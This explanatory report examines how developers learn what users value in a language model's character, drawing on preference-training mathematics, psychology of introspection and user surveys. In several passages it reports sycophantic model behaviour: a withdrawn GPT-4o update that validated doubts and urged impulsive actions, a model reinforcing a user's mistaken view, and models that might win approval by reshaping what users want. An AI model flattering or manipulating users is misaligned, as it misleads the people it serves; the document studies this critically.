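# How to find out what users value in an AI model's character

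## What users value in a model's character, and how developers learn of it

A language model is the program that writes the replies in a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Its character is how it consistently behaves towards users, including its tone, warmth, candour and readiness to disagree. Developers give a model its character in training and keep adjusting it after release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Every such update relies on some idea of what users value, which is hard to learn from users themselves. Many depend on traits they could not name, and their statements, ratings, choices and continued use can suggest different preferences.

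Suppose a woman is applying to a local arts fund for money to run a pottery class, and she pastes her draft letter into two chatbots. The first replies that the letter is persuasive and nearly ready to send, and suggests moving a comma. The second replies that she hasn't said what the money would pay for. She enjoys the first exchange more, but the second reply prompts her to add a budget, which improves the letter.

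The pottery teacher's case, including its ending, is imaginary, but Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came close to testing whether criticism from a model leads people to write better. They had 198 people write two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about a noisy neighbour. People then revised each email after feedback from one of four versions of the same model. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, another to be supportive and raise problems only gently, and another to agree even at the expense of accuracy; the fourth had no such instructions. An automated grader scored the drafts from before and after the feedback. In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the same four versions and rated how respectful, trustworthy and satisfying they found them. The research therefore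 measured performance and liking separately, as any test of the pottery teacher's case must.

### Three reasons for liking a model

People may like a model for its helpfulness, meaning how far a reply advances what the user is trying to do, not how pleasant it is to read. The critical reply was helpful in this sense. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, also distinguishes helpfulness from pleasing the user. It separates a user's immediate desires from the goals behind them, and both from background standards that the user might not mention even if asked. The pottery teacher's immediate desire is for comments on her letter, and her goal is to get the grant. A background standard might be that the letter should still sound like her.

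People may also like a model for its sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or praising a user more than the facts warrant. Flattery is sycophantic praise, but a model can also be sycophantic without complimenting the user. OpenAI says one sycophantic model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, among other things.

Sycophancy is hard to measure because identifying it depends on knowing what praise the facts warrant. Calling a letter "nearly ready to send" is flattery if the letter lacks a budget but fair if it is finished, so nobody can identify sycophancy from tone alone, and a letter has no answer key. Researchers get around this by changing something that should make no difference to the response. One of the existing tests that Naveed and Fain applied to their four versions asks for feedback on the same piece of work with and without a remark that the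 user wrote it or likes it. If the feedback is kinder with the remark, the model is responding to the user rather than the work. Another test uses pairs of stories that describe the same quarrel from opposite sides, and a model that clears both narrators of blame is siding with whoever tells the story.

Users may also prefer a model out of familiarity, the liking or ease that comes from past exposure to it, whatever its merits. Psychologists call the general form of this the mere-exposure effect, in which people tend to rate things they have met before, even meaningless shapes or characters from a foreign script, more favourably than new ones. Suppose the pottery teacher has used the praising model every day for a year. She knows how to phrase a request and where in the reply to look for the answer. This saves her time, but she would have learned the same things by using almost any other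 model for a year, so her loyalty is weak evidence about this model's character. The same doubt applies to the protests after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

Exposure can affect users' judgement in less obvious ways. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) examines whether people's feelings about their existing AI companion carry over to a generic chatbot that is new to them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) follows people through 28 days of conversation with an AI about personal matters, other matters or whatever they like. It surveys them at the start and end on whom they would rather talk to about personal issues. If a month of use can change the answer, a survey of long-standing users partly measures the product's effect on them.

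Users can choose the same model for any of these reasons. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a study designed to distinguish them. Its 500 participants talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, picked the one they would most like to keep talking to, and gave their reasons, such as that it understood them best, was easiest to talk to or gave the most useful advice. If they hadn't been asked why, choosing a system for its advice would have looked the same in the data as choosing it for the feeling of being understood.

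### Why warmth is not the problem

Warmth, meaning friendliness and expressed care in a model's manner, can occur with or without sycophancy, so developers can't simply treat everything pleasant in a model as suspect and remove it. The critical model could have told the pottery teacher that the class sounded worth running, if that was true, and then pointed to the missing budget.

People also come to a chatbot for comfort. Someone who writes to one on the night after a funeral is probably not looking for an assessment. A kind reply that contains nothing untrue serves that person's purpose, so it is helpful by the definition above. Askell and colleagues count emotional support as legitimate help, and ask that Claude also show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. How much good such support does may depend on whether the person wanted it, as the title of *AI emotional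 support is better only when chosen* suggests.

A relationship-seeking model goes further by presenting itself as a social companion and trying to build a bond with the user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varies the strength of this behaviour and, after each conversation over a month, has people rate how engaging and likeable they found the model. Repeated ratings matter because people may tire of a manner they liked at first.

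Warmth and agreement tend to occur together, and studies do not always separate them. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed both at once, so they cannot tell from the ratings which one people were responding to. If developers mistake dislike of a blunt model for a desire for flattery, they will add flattery when kinder wording would have been enough. They can also make the opposite mistake of treating every well-liked warm reply as flattery, and will then remove warmth that was helping people.

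### Stated, revealed and reflective preference

Economists and market researchers have long separated what people say they want from what they choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies this distinction to language models themselves, describes a stated preference as what a person says they want in a survey, an interview or an instruction. The pottery teacher states a preference if she writes in her chatbot's settings that she wants blunt criticism. People tend to state ideals, or give answers that sound good.

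A revealed preference is what a person's choices, ratings or behaviour imply they want. The pottery teacher reveals a preference for praise when she gives the flattering reply a thumbs-up and opens the same chatbot again the next day. Behaviour is harder to fake than a survey answer, but constraints also affect it. She may have been tired, or the critical chatbot may cost more.

A reflective preference is one a person would still endorse after learning its consequences and thinking them over. Suppose she had sent the letter unchanged and the fund had rejected it because it included no budget. If she then reread both replies and decided she preferred a model that points out gaps, she would have a reflective preference for candour. Reflection could also lead her to prefer a model that praises her work, perhaps because she writes mostly for pleasure and praise keeps her writing.

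The "would" in that definition makes it hard to apply, since most people never do the reflecting and so there is no result to observe. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people seldom have finished preferences about new situations but form them by reflecting, and that prompts to weigh trade-offs make their stated preferences more stable. If so, an interviewer who helps someone reflect also influences the answer.

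Developers still rely on reflective preference. Askell and colleagues accept a user's reliance on Claude when the person would endorse it on reflection, as with someone who wants a piece of code but does not want to learn to write it. OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the October 2026 edition about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility, but it should not treat its forecast of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. This approach lets the model point out what users did not foresee, which it would neglect if it sought immediate approval, without taking the choice away from them by acting on a private guess about what they "really" want.

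### How feedback becomes behaviour

A model first learns from a very large body of text, and then usually from examples of good replies. Next comes preference fine-tuning, further training that makes the model more likely to give the kind of reply people preferred in past comparisons.

It begins with people who read a prompt and two replies and pick the better one. Each judgement enters the dataset as a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. People can judge only so many replies, so developers train a second model, the preference model (or reward model), to predict the judgements. It takes in a prompt with a reply and returns a single number, the score. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

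P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

The left side of the formula is the probability that a person picks reply A over reply B. Score A and score B are the preference model's numbers for the two replies. Only the difference between them matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. When the scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is one half. As score A rises above score B, the minus sign makes the exponential term shrink towards zero, and the probability approaches 1. The probability is about 0.73 when score A is higher by 1, about 0.88 when it is higher by 2, and about 0.12 when it is lower by 2.

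*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, derives the formula above by assuming that every item has a hidden strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. The chance that people choose A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as exp(score) and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength gives the formula.

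Fitting the preference model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes this as adjusting the scores to minimise the average of −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the reply people chose. This penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen reply scored 2 points higher than the other reply, and about 2.13 if it scored 2 points lower.

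In the last stage, the language model writes replies to many prompts, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A manner that earns slightly higher scores on thousands of unrelated prompts can therefore become part of the language model's character, even though no rater asked for it.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the praising reply to the critical one. For that pair alone, the best-fitting lead is log(60/40), or about 0.4. This number doesn't show why the 60 chose as they did. Some may have thought the praise accurate, others may have enjoyed it, and others may have recognised the style of the chatbot they use at home. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data are not ground truth as the labels in a mathematical dataset are. Raters work under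 instructions and time pressure, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

The 0.4 also does not describe what any one rater wants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". The score depends on whom the developer sampled and how the method combines their answers. If the forty who chose criticism would choose it every time, and nothing in their prompts distinguishes them from the sixty who chose praise, training will still move their chatbot towards praise.

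Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. The pottery teacher rates the reply within a minute of getting it, but the fund makes its decision weeks later, when no one is collecting data.

Comparisons are only one of the signals that developers use in training. OpenAI describes training on several reward signals together, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. Developers can measure this last signal with approval ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a score out of 100, which users give during or just after a conversation. The relative weight of the signals shapes the resulting model, and OpenAI calls choosing the signals a difficult question. In April 2025, the company had to withdraw a GPT-4o update for being sycophantic.

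### Written principles

Developers also train models on written principles. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target that the company trains its models towards and evaluates them against. Developers can train on such a document by generating example data from it. Sharma and colleagues report that this has become common and that human feedback is still central.

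Principles let a developer aim for a trait that raters might mark down. The Model Spec's defaults, for instance, include directness, avoiding sycophancy, and warmth that suits the context. But that last default does not specify how much warmth suits a grieving user or a programmer fixing a bug. People also disagree about what belongs in the document. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 edition, presents guidance reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz objects that the new edition plays down kindness, curiosity and love of humanity as matters of style. To decide whether such traits benefit users, the developer still needs evidence.

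### The sources of evidence

Before releasing a model, OpenAI has staff talk with it at length and runs A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Other evidence comes from surveys, controlled experiments and blind comparisons, in which people judge replies without knowing which model wrote them. Hiding the model's name keeps a familiar brand name from influencing them, though a regular user may still recognise the style.

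| Source of evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Surveys and interviews | What do people say they want from a model? |
| Statements set beside choices | Do people choose the traits they say they want? |
| Approval ratings | Which replies do people like at the time, and what does training on those ratings produce? |
| Usage data | What do people use models for, and what do they return to? |
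| Experiments that vary flattery | How does sycophancy change people's opinion of a model, and their own judgement and work? |
| Experiments that vary warmth | Does a friendlier manner help people, and does its appeal last? |
| Withdrawal of a model, with blind comparisons | What do people miss, and do they still prefer it when they cannot see its name? |

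## Why people often cannot say what they value

If a researcher asked the pottery teacher why she prefers the chatbot that praised her letter, she would probably have an answer ready, perhaps that it explains things clearly. That could be the real cause of her preference or a sensible guess about herself. Psychologists have argued for about fifty years over how often such answers are guesses.

### Plausible reasons

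Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, proposed that people cannot observe the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they made a judgement, people name a cause that seems plausible. They tend to be right when the real influence is conspicuous and is something people expect to matter.

In one experiment, presented to passers-by as a consumer survey, 52 people judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

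Another experiment is closer to how people might judge a chatbot's manner. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half saw him behave coldly, with the same looks and accent. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group also got the causes backwards, saying that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him. If people treat chatbots the same way, a user who likes a model's warmth may rate its explanations as clearer and then say they like the model because it is clear.

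An experiment on fiction provides the best evidence that people were using general theories. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without two descriptive passages. Removing the passages made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported. Yet 86% of those who had read one of the passages, about a baby's messy crib, said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the version without the passages predicted almost the same effects as the readers reported, so the readers could have given their answers without any inside knowledge of their own reactions.

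These experiments don't show how often people are wrong about themselves, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. (They admit that they were no better than their subjects at predicting what would influence people.) *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) also objects to the stocking experiment. Shoppers usually looked from left to right. If they compared each pair with the one before and switched whenever the new pair seemed no worse, they would end up with the pair on the far right, because the stockings were identical. Shoppers who said they had judged quality would then be correct, and position would matter only because it set the order in which they looked.

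The objection shows that the shoppers could have been answering honestly, but a shopkeeper still couldn't learn from their answers about quality why the right-hand pair was so popular. A developer who shows raters two replies side by side has the same problem and needs to vary the order of the replies.

Newell and Shanks also cite later research in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could, so self-reports contain some information that observers lack. They recommend asking about the influences that actually affected the judgement, as soon as possible after it and with the original material in view. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept their criticism of poor measures of awareness but reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences.

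### Choice blindness

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group of people had misjudged an influence, but not which individuals had. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individual answers. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

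People noticed only 46 of 354 switches at the time, or 13%. Counting those who mentioned a switch afterwards raised this to at most 26%. Those who missed a switch gave explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones they gave for real choices. Some cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others described the face they had chosen, for instance praising a smile when the woman in the substituted photo looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

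Some people may have noticed the switch and kept quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that follow-up interviews had ruled out fear of speaking up, but two recent papers give reasons to doubt this. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two computerised versions of the experiment that measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, and later asked them to identify the switched trials.

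In the version with colour photographs, 41 people reported 56% of the switches immediately. They later identified 83% of the ones they had not reported, and their pupils had widened at many of these. With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original materials, 23 people reported 60% immediately but later identified only 29% of the rest. The original experiment therefore probably overestimated how many switches people missed, by an amount that depends on the pictures.

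Ten people in the photograph version reported no switches at the time. Nine of them said they had thought the switches were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. For anyone interviewing users, this is almost as troubling as if they had not noticed the switches, because a fluent explanation may have nothing to do with the choice it explains.

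### When giving reasons changes the preference

Asking people for reasons can also change what they like. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Before scoring the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their degree subject. The students who analysed the jams agreed less with the experts, with a correlation of 0.11 compared with 0.55 for the others, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*.

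In a second experiment, 243 students considered which courses to take. Those who analysed their reasons again moved away from expert opinion, and so did those who evaluated every attribute of every course. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to criteria that matter less, whereas rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike.

The jam result has weaknesses. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they could have misremembered the flavours. The MIT Press Reader also points out that their scores closely matched the reasons they gave, which suggests they knew the basis for their new judgements. And a student who disagrees with an expert about jam isn't necessarily wrong.

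Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) conceded that last point in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, and used the choosers' own later opinions instead of experts' opinions. They asked some of 43 women to write about why they liked or disliked each of several posters, then let all the women choose one to take home. Of the 21 who had not analysed their reasons, 20 took a Monet or a Van Gogh. Of the 22 who had, 14 did so and 8 took humorous posters. About 25 days later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied than the others, although they had liked their posters just as much when they chose them. The sample was small, but later satisfaction is a fairer test than agreement with experts.

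Wilson and colleagues think that people who give reasons focus on whatever is easiest to put into words. The length of a chatbot's reply is easy to describe, but its tact may not be. A feedback form that asks for reasons before a score could therefore lead users to give length more weight. Asking for the score first would avoid this for that reply, but giving reasons afterward might still affect how users score the next one.

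### The lens model

Someone can describe an impression accurately without knowing what produced it. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model separates the impression from the cues that produce it. Suppose the pottery teacher wants advice that will help her win the grant. She can't see directly whether a reply contains such advice, so she relies on cues she can see, such as its length, its confident tone and whether it opens with a compliment. She gives each cue some weight, usually without deciding to, forms an overall impression that the reply is informative, and bases her rating on that impression. When someone asks her to explain the rating, she says "informative" and leaves out the cues.

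A researcher can estimate the weights by collecting many of her ratings and fitting an equation to them. A very simple one might be:

rating = 50 + 5 × (length in hundreds of words) + 8 × (compliment)

Here "compliment" is 1 if the reply opens with a compliment and 0 if it doesn't. A 300-word reply that opens with a compliment gets 50 + 15 + 8 = 73, and the same reply without it gets 65. The teacher may sincerely say that she gave 73 because the reply was informative, but a developer who heard only her explanation would not learn about the 8 points the compliment added. The equation doesn't show whether the compliment was deserved or whether longer replies helped her. To find that out, the researcher would have to compare the cues with what happened to her letters.

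Researchers measure self-insight by comparing such weights with the importance people say they give each cue. Newell and Shanks review studies that did this outside AI. Slovic and colleagues (1972) found a correlation of only 0.34 between the two for 13 stockbrokers. Harries and colleagues (2000) gave an easier test to doctors who had made prescribing decisions about 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 charts of cue weights and picked the three most like their own. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It seems people can sometimes recognise a pattern in their judgements that they couldn't have described.

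The method can also produce low correlations. Longer replies often contain more detail, so a user might attend to length on one occasion and detail on another. If a researcher builds test replies in which length and detail vary independently, the equation will give each a moderate weight, even though the user may truthfully call both very important. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies the lens model to people's ratings of AI replies.

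### Preferences made on the spot

Comparing stated and estimated weights assumes that people have a settled preference to report. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that they often work one out while answering, and that the form of the question affects the result. His evidence includes choices between two bets, one offering a high chance of a small prize, the other a low chance of a large one. Many people choose the bet they are more likely to win but ask a higher price to sell the one with the larger prize. A common explanation is that setting a price draws attention to the sums of money. If people already had a settled value for each bet, they would rank the bets the same way both times.

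Users might likewise choose one chatbot over another when they see them side by side, yet give the other a higher score out of 100. That wouldn't make their preferences arbitrary. Someone who has lost a grant over a missing budget may want a candid chatbot however the question is worded. People construct their preferences most when they have little experience of what they are judging, such as two unfamiliar styles of reply.

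The mere-exposure effect contributes to these judgements too. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), Robert Zajonc showed people invented foreign words and Chinese-like characters, some once and others up to 25 times, and asked them to guess how good or bad the meanings were. The more often people had seen an item, the more favourable their guesses, although they had learned nothing about its meaning from the repetition. He also found that people liked a man more the more often they had seen his photograph.

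One explanation is that people process familiar things more easily and take that ease as a sign of quality, or a "cue" in the lens model. A user who has read hundreds of replies in one style finds the next one easy to read and calls it "clear" or "natural". The user means this as praise for the reply, but a newcomer might not find it clear.

Users may not notice such a change in themselves. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell (1970), which Nisbett and Wilson recount, people wrote essays against their own opinions and shifted towards the view they had argued for. When the researchers asked these people what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. Asking long-standing users whether a model has changed their tastes may therefore reveal little. A developer would do better to ask about those tastes before and after a period of use.

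### What a choice proves

If people's explanations are this unreliable, researchers can instead infer preferences from choices, as economists have long done. This doesn't require people to introspect. Choices also often take time or money, which people have reason not to waste. And the method lets people judge their own interests, rather than leaving that to an expert who may think they should want something else.

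Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how AI researchers turned this idea into mathematics. The usual model allows for some error:

P(c) is proportional to exp(β × U(c))

P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c, and U(c) is how much the person can expect to value it. β measures how reliably people choose what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the option with the highest U(c). With two options and β = 1, the equation becomes the formula that preference models use to turn scores into choice probabilities.

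Its weakness is that it treats mistakes as random noise. Raters who want accurate answers but consistently mistake confidence for accuracy will appear to want confidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that choices alone cannot settle such questions. For example, if a rater values praise 0.4 more than criticism and β is 1, the rater picks praise about 60% of the time. If the rater instead values criticism 0.4 more and β is −1, meaning they tend to choose what they value less, the two minus signs in the equation cancel and the rater still picks praise about 60% of the time. The second case is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption from outside the data.

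The economist Amartya Sen's *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) argues that social codes can lead people to act as if they had preferences they lack. His *Rational Fools* (1977) includes a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and is angry when he takes the large apple. The second asks which one the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. The first boy would have taken the small apple out of manners, so his choice would not have shown that he preferred it. Some people may likewise give a chatbot a thumbs-up out of politeness, or select a blunt one because they think they ought to accept criticism.

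Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian, in *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), distinguish the preferences that explain a person's choices from those that represent their actual interests. They expect a wider gap between the two when people choose passively, have little experience, face complicated options, respond to marketing or must weigh the present against the future. Employees, for example, often keep their employer's default retirement savings arrangement. Similarly, a user who has never opened a chatbot's personality settings has hardly chosen its personality. Flattery also sets the present against the future, since it is pleasant at once and any harm usually comes later.

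Limited options and habit also make it harder to infer what people value from their choices. The pottery teacher's choice can't show that she prefers praise to kindly worded criticism, because she wasn't shown any kindly worded criticism. If she opens the same chatbot every morning, she may be doing so out of habit. Economists have also modelled people whose impulsive preferences differ from their considered ones, and usage data may reflect the impulsive ones.

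Beshears and colleagues suggest remedies such as requiring an active decision and giving more weight to people who have had time to learn. Experienced chatbot users are also the most exposed to one model's style, so giving their preferences more weight reintroduces the effect of familiarity. A developer could reduce that problem by consulting people who have spent time with several models.

### Where reflection stops

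Reflective preference, meaning what people would endorse once they knew the consequences, seems to avoid many of these objections, but the definition doesn't specify how long they should reflect or on which consequences. After the fund rejects her letter, the pottery teacher decides she wants candour. Three months later she notices that criticism has put her off writing and wants praise again. The following year she wins a grant after a harsh review and goes back to wanting candour. She has thought about real consequences each time, and the definition gives no way to tell which answer is final.

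*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people have preferences at several time horizons and levels of abstraction, and that it is unclear which should take priority. If interacting with an AI also shapes preferences, a model could earn a user's approval by changing what the user wants. The fact that a model satisfies expressed preferences wouldn't show whether it had respected the user's own aims or changed them.

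The women in the poster experiment analysed why they liked a picture, which is different from learning what it would be like to live with it. Reflective preference calls for the second sort of information, which they got from three weeks with the poster on the wall. So the experiment doesn't show that reflection in general makes people choose worse.

A developer may not need to know what a user would want after reflecting fully. If the teacher still wants candour after seeing the fund's decision, waiting a few weeks and hearing the best case for praise, her preference is stable enough to act on. If her answer changes each time, she may have no settled preference, and letting her switch between candour and praise would be more honest than choosing one on behalf of her "true" self.

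### Preferences and values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem is not only one of measurement. They argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, so a preference is a poor substitute for the values behind it. The pottery teacher may value both honesty and encouragement without having a fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other, but a single score requires such a rate. A score also doesn't capture the meaning of words such as "informative". A reply that gives the wrong deadline for the grant misinforms her, even if she rates it highly.

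One proposal is that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, much as people expect a doctor to meet the standards of medicine and not just please patients. Everyone with a stake in the assistant's behaviour would negotiate those standards.

A defender of preferences can reply that the negotiators must still say what they want, and that their answers will be as open to error as anyone else's. Letting experts write the standards would avoid some of those errors, but users would lose much of their say over a tool they rely on. This argument is a strong reason to keep using preferences as evidence of what the standards should be and of whether a model meets them, but a weaker reason to train on a single score. The teacher could agree that a writing assistant should always mention a missing budget, and still give a lower rating to the reply that mentions that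 hers is missing.

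## Surveys and interviews

People who misjudge why they like a chatbot can still say what annoyed them yesterday, describe a good reply and say what they wish the chatbot would do. Their choices reveal little of this. The pottery teacher, for instance, could tell an interviewer that she wants kindly worded criticism, which neither of her chatbots offers.

Researchers ask in several ways, and the method affects what they hear.

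| Method | Sample question about a model's character | What it brings out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance scale | From 0 to 100, how important is it that the model tells you when you are wrong? | Differences between people on the same trait | A high score costs nothing, so people can rate every trait highly |
| Free text | In a few sentences, how should an ideal assistant behave? | Traits and words the researcher had not thought of | People leave out what they take for granted |
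| Open interview | Tell me about the last reply that irritated you. | Incidents, reasons and mixed feelings | A fluent reason may be a guess, and the interviewer's reactions can steer it |
| Interview by an AI | You called it patient. What does that let you do? | Similar detail from thousands of people | People may try to please a friendly interviewer |
| Diary or probe study | Which of today's replies would you change? Or: here is a description of your tastes; what is wrong with it? | Details people would soon forget, and reactions to something concrete | Keeping the diary or reading the description can change the person's view |

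### Ratings and free descriptions

With an importance scale, everyone answers the same question, so a researcher can check whether, say, older users care more about candour than younger ones. But the researcher has to choose the traits in advance, and respondents don't have to trade one trait off against another.

PRISM, a dataset released in 2024, contains free text as well as importance ratings that can be compared with people's choices. The free text came from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. The survey asked them to imagine telling an AI model how to behave, and to describe in two to five sentences the traits it should always show and anything they didn't want to see. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed these answers, with a researcher marking which of about 50 values each one requested or rejected.

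Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the answers. The next most common values were friendliness or care (23%), usefulness (22%), and politeness (22%). In 18% of the answers, respondents objected to a model that is biased or tries to influence its users.

Most people who wanted truthfulness just used words such as "factual" or "accurate", but those who elaborated disagreed about what it involves. Some wanted to hear every side and decide for themselves. Others wanted sources, preferably ones that reflected expert consensus, and a few wanted the facts even if they were unpopular. If someone asked about an unconventional diet, a reply that gave only the medical consensus, with citations, would satisfy the second group. The first group would also want to hear from the diet's defenders, and the third might call the reply censorship. An instruction to "be truthful" is therefore too vague to settle which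 group a model should satisfy.

People disagreed more openly about whether a model should seem human. Of the 15% who raised the subject, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. One person thought that even "a false compassion would go a long way", while others found a sociable AI creepy. Some set conditions that a rater choosing between two replies could not express, such as that a model should sound human only if the user asks.

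The answers averaged about 40 words, and the median respondent finished the whole survey of roughly 20 questions in 13 minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore treat the answers as whatever was foremost in people's minds. The 77% who didn't ask for friendliness might still dislike a rude model. The 77% figure is also rough. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two coders' agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Friendliness was one of the categories they interpreted differently. The coding scheme had no category for sycophancy, so the study doesn't show how many people would object to excessive praise.

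### Interviews and AI interviewers

An interviewer can ask what someone means by "truthful", but interviewing thousands of people takes a lot of work. *Can AI interview?* (2026) traces this conflict between scale and depth to the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, who described it in 1944. AI interviewers are an attempt to get both, since they can ask every participant follow-up questions based on their answers.

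People seem to give AI interviewers answers of reasonable quality. *AInterviewer* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned people to a text interview with either a trained human or an AI. Both sets of answers scored 4.9 on average for relevance. Answers to the human interviewers scored slightly higher for specificity (3.8 compared with 3.5), but the difference could have been due to chance. The AI collected more text overall because it took less time to write its questions.

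People may also be franker with a machine. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) cites years of research suggesting that people disclose more about sensitive subjects in automated surveys than to human interviewers. It also cites a finding that people revealed more about themselves to more conversational chatbots, but were slightly more likely to give answers that made them look good. This could bias the results when a developer uses a warm chatbot to ask people about warmth.

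The largest study of this kind is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026). The company first tried its interviewer, a version of Claude, on 1,250 professionals. Then, for one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" It also asked whether AI had ever brought that closer, and what kind of AI development would go against the person's hopes or values. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

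Follow-up questions changed some of the answers. Many people first talked about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what it would make possible, they described having more room for life outside work. For example, someone who first asked to automate email might want more time with family. In the final count, 19% mainly wanted to do better work and 11% mainly wanted free time.

The main questions were about AI's role in people's lives, but its character came up too. People who used AI to think, learn or get emotional support often mentioned its patience, availability and lack of judgement. Sycophancy worried 10.8% of the people interviewed. One American said that Claude had reinforced a mistaken view of family problems and should have been more critical. The interviewer didn't ask about sycophancy specifically, so more people might have objected to it if asked.

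Praise and complaints could be about the same behaviour. A user who praises a model for never judging may mean that it is patient with basic questions, or that it says nothing about serious flaws in a draft. An interviewer has to ask for an example to find out which. People also had mixed feelings that a single score would hide. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear depending on it.

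Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees were active users who already found Claude worth using, and that asking about hopes first may have made the answers more positive. The interviewees were unlikely to include people who had left because they disliked Claude's character. The interviewer was also a version of Claude, and at least one person addressed it as "you" when describing past conversations with Claude. Some people may have softened their criticism because they were speaking to the product they were criticizing.

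### Laddering

The follow-up questions about email resemble laddering, a method that *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) describes for market researchers. The interviewer first gets someone to name a difference between products, for instance by presenting three and asking how two are alike and unlike the third. After the person says which side they prefer, the interviewer asks "Why is that important to you?" and repeats the question after each answer.

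The answers tend to move from an attribute of the product to its consequences for the person, and then to a personal value. In a study of salty snacks, one woman said that the strong taste of flavoured chips made her eat less, which stopped her getting fat, gave her a better figure and improved her self-esteem. Researchers can count such links across many interviews and map the most common ones. According to *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), a plan for a study that uses laddering, the interviewer has reached a value when the why-questions end, though "goal" is sometimes a better word.

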